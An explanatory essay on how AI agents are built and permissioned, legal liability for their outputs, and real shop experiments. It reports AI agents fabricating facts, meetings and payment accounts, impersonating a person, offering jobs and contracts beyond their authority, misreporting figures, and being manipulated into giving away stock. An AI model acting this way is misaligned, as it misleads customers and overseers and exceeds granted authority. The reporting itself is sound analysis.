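# AI agents as ordinary software: how they are built, what they are permitted to do, and who answers for the results

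## How a program turns a language model into an agent

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose its actions. The program sends text to the model, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply specifies, sends the model the result, and repeats. Companies use agents to write software, search the web, answer customers, update databases and spend money. The model's replies are sometimes wrong, and because the program acts through real accounts, a wrong reply can cause it to delete a file or pay the wrong person.

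Programmers have argued about the word "agent" since at least the 1990s. The software developer Simon Willison collected competing definitions for a couple of years before concluding in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that the program offers to the model, such as searching the web or sending an email. The loop is the repetition described above. Willison takes the goal to imply a stopping condition, which the loop needs in order to end.

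OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, has used a vaguer definition. Willison quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, on "AI systems that can do work for you independently", and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* opens with much the same wording. The guide then lists a model, tools and instructions, with a loop at the centre, so OpenAI's engineers and Willison seem to have the same construction in mind. The wording still matters for questions of responsibility, because "independently" leaves out the people who picked the tools, wrote the instructions and supplied the passwords.

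### The loop

Programmers call the ordinary code around the model the harness. Here is one in outline, for a refund agent at a small online shop (an invented example):

```
history = [instructions, customer_message]
repeat at most 20 times:
    reply = model(history, tool_descriptions)
    append reply to history
    if reply has no tool call: return reply
    for each call in reply:
        if permitted(call): result = run(call, credentials)
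        else:               result = "refused"
        append result to history
hand the case to a member of staff
```

The history starts with the shop's instructions (its refund policy, say) and the customer's message. The harness sends the history to the model along with descriptions of the tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* defines a tool description as a name, guidance on when to use the tool, and a specification of its arguments. The refund agent has three tools: `look_up_order`, `send_email` and `issue_refund`.

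A language model retains nothing between requests, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, so the harness has to send the entire history again in every round. The agent's apparent memory is this growing text, which the harness keeps. Models can take in only so much text at once. When the history in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version (Bolin 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The shorter version presumably omits some details.

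The model's reply is either prose or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness reads the call, decides whether to run it and, if so, runs it with a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets a program act on another system. The scope of a credential is the set of operations it allows. The refund agent's harness holds one credential each for the order database, the email account and the payment service. The model receives none of them unless someone has left one in the history or in a file that a tool can read.

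Part of the harness can run outside the deployer's own computer. For a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and returns the results. The model still only produces text, but part of the harness then belongs to the company that trained the model, which could matter when someone asks who carried out an action.

Suppose the shop writes "never refund more than $100" in its instructions. The model receives that sentence as more input and may still produce a call for a $400 refund. If the shop puts the same limit into `permitted`, it becomes a permission, a rule that software outside the model enforces. Codex uses both methods. Bolin describes a message from the harness to the model that lists the folders it may write to and specifies when to ask the user for approval. Separately, a sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands)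 confines Codex's own command-line tool. The sandbox does not cover tools the user has added from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of offering tools to models. A user who adds one of these tools extends what the agent can do, but may not know what checks the tool comes with.

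The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call or when the loop reaches a set limit (20 rounds in the outline). A reply without a tool call shows only that the model has stopped requesting actions, so the job may be unfinished. The harness itself can also end a run incorrectly. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system that combines several agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had crashed the run, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

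Willison says a simple tool loop takes only a few dozen lines of code on top of a model provider's interface, though a good one takes much more work.

### A wrong refund, step by step

A customer emails the shop to say that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The harness adds her email to the history and starts the loop.

| Round | What the model produced | What the harness did |
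|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to `look_up_order` for order 4417 | Confirmed that the order matched the sender's address, queried the database, and added the result to the history: one kettle, $38; one coffee grinder, $89; both delivered |
| 2 | A call to `issue_refund` for order 4417, amount $89, reason "cracked on arrival" | Confirmed that $89 was below the order total of $127 and below the shop's $100 cap, sent the request to the payment service, and added "refund completed" |
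| 3 | A call to `send_email` apologising and confirming an $89 refund for the kettle | Confirmed the address, sent the email, and added "sent" |
| 4 | A sentence reporting that the refund was complete, with no tool call | Ended the loop and closed the case |

The kettle cost $38. The shop has paid the customer $51 too much and said in writing that the larger sum was right. The correct price was in the history from the first round onwards, and everything except the model worked as its programmers intended. The checks in `permitted` covered the order and the amount, but not which item was broken.

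Better code could have prevented this mistake. OpenAI advises programmers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. In its example, the customer has already picked the order from a menu, so the refund function should take no arguments and the code should supply the order number. The shop could also have customers click on the damaged item and have the code look up its price in the database, so that the model couldn't get the amount wrong. The model could still approve a refund that the policy doesn't allow, or follow an instruction that a dishonest customer had planted in the email (prompt injection).

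A slow payment service can also cause a loss. Suppose the service times out and the harness reports an error. Conventional payment software resends the same request with the same identifying key, so that the service can discard the duplicate. An agent's model instead writes a new request. Wang and colleagues point out that the new request may differ in content, so that a key derived from the first one no longer matches. The customer might then get two refunds.

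### Errors over many steps

The refund took four rounds, but many tasks take far more. If a task has n steps, and each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the probability that all of them succeed is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail about two in five of its fifty-step tasks, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. At 95%, it would fail more than nine in ten.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, developed a continuous version. He measured a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it, and assumed that an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute of that time. Success rates then fall exponentially with task length, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model also implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about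 a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. The model fit the measurements available in 2025 well.

Ord has since abandoned the hypothesis. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his newer conclusion, that the risk of failure seems to decline as a task goes on, but argues that the data can't establish this either, because the curves average over tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a success rate of 0.999 per step and the other half 0.95, with every step independent. Over fifty steps, the easy tasks succeed 95% of the time and the hard ones 8%, for an average of about 51%. Someone who knew only the average rate per step (0.9745) would have predicted 27%. The risk is constant within each task, but the average risk appears to fall because the hard tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly easy ones. Finding out how risk changes within a task requires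 running the same task many times.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested whether multiplying the success rates for individual subtasks predicts success on a whole chain. They work at Postman, which sells tools for connecting programs to one another, and they built simulated online services in which an agent has to complete chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks. Across 19 models, 93% of attempts at single subtasks succeeded. Multiplying the subtask rates predicted 41.4% success on chains of 20, but the actual rate was 74.4%, excluding two services whose 20-step chains no model completed. Including those services lowers the actual rate to 60.9%. The researchers acknowledge that part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain could pass even if the agent had skipped some intermediate steps. The rest plausibly reflects correlation between subtasks, since a model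 that does well on the early parts of a service tends to do well on the later ones.

Agents also repair some of their mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 records of agents operating desktop programs and websites, mostly with models from 2025. They found 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. The recovery rate was 54.8% on the desktop tasks and 32.8% on the web tasks. If an agent repairs half of its errors, a 99% success rate per step rises to 99.5%, and the chance of completing 50 steps correctly rises from about 61% to about 78%.

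Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the first mistake, which typically came within the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed the account it was logged into "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. A language model annotated the runs, and because all of them failed, they can't show how often agents catch their errors in general. They do suggest that when an agent misses an early error, more rounds of the same loop often don't help.

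For a shop, then, pⁿ is probably too gloomy a forecast of how many cases the agent will finish. But it doesn't account for actions that nobody can undo, which should worry the shop most. An agent that notices in round 5 that it refunded the wrong item has barely "recovered", because the money has gone. For the same reason, a single success rate can make agents that handle money look more reliable than they are. When Wan and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every task, the models succeeded at least once on 85% to 92% of tasks, but all five times on 42% to 86%. The second range is more relevant to a shop, because it can't issue a refund five times and keep the best one.

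### What a cap does

Suppose the shop's agent issues 10,000 refunds in a year and gets 1% of them wrong. With a cap of $100 per refund, those 100 mistakes can cost at most $10,000. The true figure would be lower because many of those customers were owed something (the kettle case cost $51).

The estimate of 100 wrong refunds depends on the error rate, and it is less reliable if errors cluster. One badly worded sentence in the instructions could cause no wrong refunds for months and then 600 in a weekend. The cap doesn't depend on any probability, because no single refund can exceed $100 whatever the model outputs, provided the limit is in code that the model can't alter.

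However, a cap on each refund does not limit the number of refunds. An agent could split a $400 refund into four, or pay the same customer every time she writes. So the shop also needs a limit per order and a limit on the daily total. With a daily limit of $500, even the bad weekend costs at most $1,000. These limits work best when something outside the harness enforces them. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, describes letting a programming agent launch applications on a commercial hosting service. He created a separate organisation there, gave it a budget of $5, and issued the agent a key that worked only inside it. A bug in the harness could not have raised the budget, because the hosting company enforced it. This setup applies the security principle of least privilege, that a program should hold only the authority its current task requires.

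Caps suit refunds because refunds are measured in dollars. The harm from an email that reveals a customer's address to a stranger, or from a deleted database, has no similar number to cap. OpenAI recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. It also recommends pausing for a check before the risky tools run. By that standard, `look_up_order` is low risk and `issue_refund` is high risk, even with the cap.

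### The parties and the law

An agent can't pay for a wrong refund, because software owns nothing and a court can't order it to pay. Willison cites a 1979 IBM training slide with the line "A computer can never be held accountable." The word "agent" can mislead here because it has an older legal meaning. In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else, the principal, and to make contracts on the principal's behalf. Present law generally treats a program as something people use, without legal standing of its own.

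Claims are therefore made by and against people and companies. The model developer trains the language model. The agent vendor builds the harness and sells it as a product. The deployer, here the shop, puts the agent into use and gives it credentials. The user, here the customer, gives it a task. A third party is someone who is affected by the agent's actions but has no contract with any of them. If the customer is buying the coffee grinder as a present for a friend, and the agent emails the friend's home address to a stranger, the friend is a third party. One person or company can fill several roles. OpenAI both trains models and distributes Codex, and a programmer who runs Codex on her own laptop is both deployer and user. But Surapani and colleagues observe that the component that chooses an action, the person who requested the task, the system that holds the credentials and the service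 that receives the request may all be separate.

Contract is the most direct route. A contract is a set of promises that a court will enforce between those who made them. If the agent refuses a refund that the terms of sale promise, the customer can sue the shop on those terms without having to show that anyone was careless. The shop in turn has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the model developer. What the shop can recover from the vendor depends on the wording of their contract, and software suppliers commonly exclude or cap their liability. Most legal systems would let the shop ask for the $51 back, since people who receive money by mistake generally have to return it, but pursuing it may take more staff time than it is worth. The friend with the leaked address has no contract to sue on.

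Negligence is legal responsibility for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and it doesn't require a contract. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The court would look at what people did, such as whether the shop tested the agent before connecting it to the payment service, and whether the vendor shipped a harness without any checks or ignored complaints about it. Courts in common-law countries such as the United States and England often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, where nobody was injured and no property was damaged. This limit matters a lot for agents because many of their errors cause only financial loss.

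Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product claim from its maker, again without a contract. Liability is often strict, meaning the maker is responsible for the harm without proof of carelessness. But American courts that judge a product's design tend to ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, which is close to a negligence test. Product liability may not apply to harm caused by an agent, because American courts disagree on whether software is a product and the rules mainly cover injury and property damage. They don't cover a wrong refund, but they might cover burst pipes if an agent turned off a building's heating in January.

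Statutes add duties that apply whatever the parties have agreed. Computer-crime laws punish access to a computer without permission. The main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, also allows some victims to sue. It requires intent, so a court has to identify a person or company whose intent counts, as well as decide whose permission was needed. Consumer-protection laws depend less on intent. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the commission doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. A shop whose agent emails customers a false account of their refund rights could face a claim under such laws even if no employee had written or read the emails.

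## The Air Canada chatbot and companies bound by what their software says

Suppose the shop removes the refund agent's access to orders and payments, so that it can only write to customers. The agent can no longer pay anyone the wrong amount, but it can still wrongly tell a customer that the shop will pay it. An airline's chatbot made a mistake of this kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

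### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page on the site, where the airline stated that it did not grant the discount after the trip.

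Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The airline refused. An employee later conceded by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also linked to the correct page.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, characterised this as "in effect" a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, though press accounts often attribute that phrase to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was just a part of the website, he wrote, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The argument would have been strange even if Moffatt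 had been typing to a human, because companies are ordinarily responsible for what their employees tell customers in the course of the job.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that covers careless statements and can compensate for purely financial losses. Besides the usual elements of negligence, Moffatt had to show that the airline's statement was untrue or misleading and that it was reasonable to rely on it. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved every element. He considered the reliance reasonable because he saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not.

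His finding of carelessness is less well supported. The decision mentions no evidence about how Air Canada had tested or supervised the chatbot, and Rivers seems to have inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and its contradiction with the other page. On that reasoning, a company whose chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer about its own prices would struggle to show that it had not been negligent.

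Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. (His itemised figures give damages of C$670.88, but two C$10 errors lowered the award.) Air Canada had also pointed to its contract terms but never filed them, so Rivers rejected that defence for lack of proof. An airline that filed its terms might have done better, and the decision does not bind other courts.

Nothing in the decision supports the common description of Moffatt as a case about hallucination, meaning a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may well have been an older kind that picks from answers people have written in advance, in which case an employee might have written the false sentence. The result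 doesn't depend on which kind of chatbot it was. The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

### Why a program is not a legal agent

American law reaches a similar position more explicitly. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that judges often follow but are not bound by, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by DeMott, the law professor who led the Restatement's drafting, explains why. Both the principal and the agent in an agency relationship must be persons, meaning that they can hold rights and owe duties, which a company can do but a program cannot. A program therefore has the same status as a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, the consequences under agency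 law fall on its user, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated the fault.

This is less generous to companies than it may look. If a delivery driver takes the firm's van on a private errand and hits someone, the firm can sometimes escape liability because the driver was acting outside the job. DeMott rejects that comparison for software. A company can't say that its program went off on an errand of its own. (California has since legislated against a related defence in AB 316.)

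Treating software as a legal agent would also bring in arguments about authority. DeMott recounts an American case from 2006 in which a man emailed a railway company from an address at a firm called Recovery Express, took delivery of old railcars, and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. The railway sued Recovery Express and lost, because an email address alone was not a good reason to believe the man could commit the firm to the purchase. If Recovery Express had instead set up a program to order railcars and it had ordered too many, the firm would have found it much harder to disown the emails.

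The comparison with a typewriter has an obvious weakness, because a language model can produce a sentence that nobody at the company wrote, read or wanted. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, points out that the Restatement's commentary classes programs as instruments only "at present", and argues that its drafters had simple automated programs in mind. Powell would recognise systems that can handle unanticipated situations as persons under agency law. But this wouldn't have made it easier for Moffatt to recover anything. Moffatt would still have had to seek payment from the airline, as principal, and the airline could then have disputed whether its chatbot had authority to describe the refund policy.

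Agency law can still help identify problems with AI agents. Kolt (2026) uses it to identify problems such as information that the agent has and the principal lacks, and doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on software. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also use it to list harms to avoid, but oppose applying it directly because AI agents are "fundamentally software". They would rather prevent many of the harms through engineering. Neither approach requires a court to treat the program as a party.

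### Google's summaries and a promise in Hangzhou

The instrument view does not settle what a company has said through its software. Courts in Munich and Hangzhou have both considered that question for software that does use generative AI, and the claimant won in Munich but lost in Hangzhou.

Google's search engine displays AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, alongside its links. When someone searched for a Munich publishing house with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, invoices after phone calls that never happened, and frequent name changes. The system had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

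Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. German law generally requires search engines to act on a result only after someone has told them of an obvious violation. The regional court LG München I (2026) rejected the comparison on 28 May and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The summaries had their own wording and structure and contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google chose to offer the feature and controlled the algorithms. It could also check a summary against the pages it drew on, which is much easier than checking whether a stranger's website is truthful. The judges added that the publisher would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the accusations.

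Google also argued that users know they have to check AI answers and can follow the links. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse the person who made it, and compared users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

The court issued an interim order requiring Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Under the German rule, the publisher did not have to prove that Google was at fault. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google planned to appeal.

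The Hangzhou case involved a general-purpose chat app. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked it about admissions at a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When Liang objected, the app replied that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if the information proved wrong. After he pasted in the university's own admissions information, the app said it had been wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. Neither side appealed.

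The court's reasons appear in Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a legal newspaper's report on what it calls China's first hallucination lawsuit. The judges agreed with the Restatement that an AI system is not a person and can't act as anyone's agent. They then asked whether the promise could count as the company's own, and gave three further reasons why it could not:

- The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or communicating its own intentions.
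- Social and commercial custom did not yet make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise of this kind.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

Liang also claimed compensation for the false information itself. The court declined to apply the strict liability that Chinese law imposes for defective products. It classed the app as a service, so Liang had to prove fault, and it found none. The company had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used standard techniques to improve accuracy, such as retrieving documents for the model to draw on. Liang said he had missed a chance to apply to the university but offered no evidence of any loss.

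### What separates the outcomes

Two differences seem to matter most, and neither concerns the technology. The first is whether the company had deployed the software to provide information on the subject. Air Canada used its chatbot to inform customers about its terms. The Hangzhou company offered a general tool for generating text and looking things up, and had not set it up to settle complaints. If Air Canada's chatbot had generated a promise to pay Moffatt 100,000 yuan for any wrong answer, I doubt even a sympathetic tribunal would have found it reasonable to rely on that. But if the Hangzhou app had misstated the price of its own paid subscription, the court's second and third reasons would look much weaker.

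The second is what the claimant wanted and could prove. Moffatt had receipts for a specific overpayment. Liang had no provable loss and was asking for money based on a promise. The Munich publisher asked only for an order to stop, which German courts grant without proof of fault. The publisher had also never used the feature or agreed to any terms, so a warning shown to Google's users would have done little to protect its reputation.

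The courts' one substantive disagreement is over how much control providers have. The Hangzhou judges thought providers can't sufficiently foresee or control what a model generates, and counted this against strict liability. The Munich judges held Google responsible partly because nobody else could influence the system. Both descriptions are accurate, since a provider can't predict individual sentences but does decide whether to publish them unchecked. The Munich view seems stronger where the provider can check the output against a known source, as an airline can with its own fare rules.

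The result can be different when a government deploys the chatbot, as New York City did with MyCity. The city launched it in 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported that it was giving illegal advice, including that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The site warned that answers might be wrong. An employer who followed the advice would still have broken the law, and probably could not have held the city to what the chatbot said. New York courts rarely let anyone rely on an official's mistake to avoid a legal requirement. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the state's highest court refused to hold the city to a building permit its officials had issued in error. A wrong answer from MyCity would therefore mostly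 harm the employer who believed it and the workers who lost their tips.

### When the software can change the booking

Air Canada's chatbot could only produce text, so its mistake did not pay out any money. Moffatt's refund request went to employees, who refused it. If the same software had been able to issue refunds, it might have paid Moffatt at once, and the airline would have had to decide whether to ask for the money back. If it could cancel bookings, a misreading could leave a passenger without a seat, which the airline may already have resold. That passenger could sue for breach of contract. Software that sells tickets also makes contracts, which raises separate questions.

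However, a tool call is easier to check than a sentence. Desai and Riedl emphasise that software agents act through APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other, and that an API's owner decides which requests it accepts. An airline's booking system can therefore reject requests to change its cheapest tickets, much as the shop's code enforced the refund cap, but no equally simple check would catch a false sentence about bereavement fares.

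τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, measures how well models follow such rules when the code does not enforce them. Yao, Shinn and colleagues published it in 2024 at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. One language model plays a customer with a hidden goal, such as changing a flight. The model under test receives the company's written policy and tools for reading and altering a database. In the airline tasks, the policy warns that the booking tools don't check all the rules, so the model has to do so. The grading software compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the replies contained any information the customer needed.

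The researchers also measured consistency with `pass^k`, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With six successes in eight attempts and k = 4, the estimate is 15/70, or about 21%.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, among the best models at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its `pass^8` in retail was below 25%, which is poor, but it would have been about 2% if every retail task had had the same 61% chance of success. The failures must therefore have clustered in certain tasks, as in the earlier example of mixed easy and hard tasks. An airline can look for the kinds of request that fail repeatedly and send them to staff.

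Later models score much higher. τ²-bench, a 2025 successor, adds telephone-support tasks in which the customer also has to operate a device. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% on the airline tasks and 98% on the telephone ones, with added instructions aimed at known failures. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so these figures are dated.

The airline scores also call for caution. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a program that did nothing would pass 38% of the original airline tasks, a higher share than GPT-4o passed. In many of those tasks the right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. A refusal with a false explanation could also leave it unchanged, so the scores could miss the kind of error Moffatt complained about.

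The grading can also err in the other direction. In one τ²-bench task, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, and the agent is expected to refuse. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had instead upgraded the ticket to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flights. The benchmark counted this as a failure. A real customer might have been pleased, and the airline would have had to decide whether it meant to allow the change. If it did not, it could add a check to the booking system that refuses flight changes on any ticket originally sold as basic economy.

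## Shops run by a language model: Anthropic's and Andon Labs' experiments

The airline in τ-bench is simulated, so a wrong rebooking there harms no one. By March 2025, Anthropic was running a test in its San Francisco office in which a version of Claude ran a small shop with real stock and real customers. Its partner was Andon Labs, a start-up that evaluates AI agents. Andon Labs has since opened its own shop on a San Francisco street, run by an agent that has a payment card and recruits staff.

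### Claudius and its tools

The office shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius and called the experiment Project Vend. The harness gave the model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search, a notebook, a way to change prices at the checkout, and access to Slack, the workplace chat program where customers made requests. The model needed the notebook because the shop's full history would have been too long for it to take in at once. Claudius also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking someone to restock the fridge, but it couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model.

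Most of the failures involved what these tools accepted. Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time Claudius told them to send the money to an account it had made up. If a stranger had owned an account with that name, the money would have gone to that person. The Slack tool passed on whatever the model wrote, including payment details. The harness could have inserted the correct account, in line with OpenAI's advice not to make a model fill in information the program already has.

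The checkout tool accepted prices below cost. After one employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came when Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. Claudius also missed a chance to profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. It replied that it would keep the request in mind.

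Customers could also get discounts by asking for them on Slack. One customer pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when employees were 99% of the customers. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The announcement was only a message, and apparently nothing in the software stopped the model from issuing more codes.

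The strangest failure began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking service. It claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, and the next morning promised to deliver orders itself in a blue blazer and a red tie. When challenged, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. The episode ended after Claudius noticed that it was 1 April and recorded in its notes an invented meeting in which security had explained everything as an April Fool's joke.

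Anthropic doesn't know what set this off. The consequences stayed small partly because Claudius had limited tools. It couldn't hire another restocking service, and its emails couldn't reach a real supplier. With a working email account, it could have cancelled a contract that evening.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop, but expected better instructions and tools to fix many of the problems.

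### Better tools and a second Claude in charge

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, describes the experiment's second phase. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, replaced the old one. Claudius got a customer database, a web browser, and a tool for creating payment links, so that it could collect money before ordering. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which made sales below cost less likely, though it didn't prevent them.

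Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product, and counted this among the most effective changes. Prices rose and quoted delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic writes of "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but it did this through the prompt and describes no code that would have stopped Claudius from skipping the check. Purchases were more firmly limited because the harness had no payment interface, so Claudius had to go to a person before buying anything.

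Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made several at once and customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which probably helped little. Cash set sales targets and received reports in a separate Slack channel. It announced that all financial decisions needed its approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved.

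Cash refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both reduce the shop's revenue just as discounts do. Anthropic suspects that the business started making money despite Cash, its chief executive. Some mornings, Anthropic's staff found that the two agents had been exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. In one of its ordinary business updates, on a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, Cash misstated the amount still needed by about $64.

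Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared many blind spots. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Claudius proposes 100 bad discounts to a reviewer that normally catches 90% of bad proposals. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the causes of Claudius's mistakes, about 10 bad discounts get through. But if Claudius proposed all 100 because customers told it touching stories, and the same stories persuade the reviewer 70% of the time, about 70 get through, even though the reviewer might still catch 90% of other kinds of mistakes.

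A second copy can still catch random slips, such as a wrong subtraction, because it is unlikely to make the same one. It can also help if given different information, such as the price history instead of the customer's story. But for a rule as simple as a minimum margin, code would have been cheaper and more reliable than another model. Anthropic had more success with Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise, and says this was partly because Clothius's job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

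The onion contract is the best example of both agents missing the same problem. An engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and proposed fixing the price of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. If the market price was higher, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop. Neither agent had asked whether the deal was legal before another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans trading in onion futures. Cash then cancelled the plan, though a lawyer might dispute whether the act covered a deal with an office shop, since it was aimed at organised exchanges.

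Claudius also tried to hire someone. After an employee reported shoplifting, it offered him or her a job as the shop's security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage of $16.50. When a colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ people, it replied that the CEO would have had to approve the offer anyway. Given Cash's record as CEO, that was a weak safeguard. During a vote on the new manager's name, Claudius accepted an employee's unsupported claim about how his or her department had voted, and announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected CEO. The people running the experiment had to reverse the result.

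In these cases, the organisers or employees who happened to be reading the chat made the correction. Anthropic also let *Wall Street Journal* reporters attack the system in their own newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

### A shop with a lease and a payroll

Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district on 1 April 2026. It gave an agent called Luna, also built on Claude, internet access, a company payment card and $100,000 to spend, and left it to set up a profitable shop. The card removed the check on purchases that Project Vend had kept. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name on the shop's website, mentions orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no person had approved in advance. Andon Labs relies more on monitoring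 the agent. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a separate system that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company's staff, who can then intervene.

The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* lists some purchases and plans that went wrong. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spare ones on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, possibly because of a location menu on the review site Yelp. Two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division wanted to buy something while Luna was offline, but nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take payment. They received two broken mugs after about two weeks of emails and broken payment links. Under least privilege, a task can stall if the only holder of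 the necessary permission goes offline.

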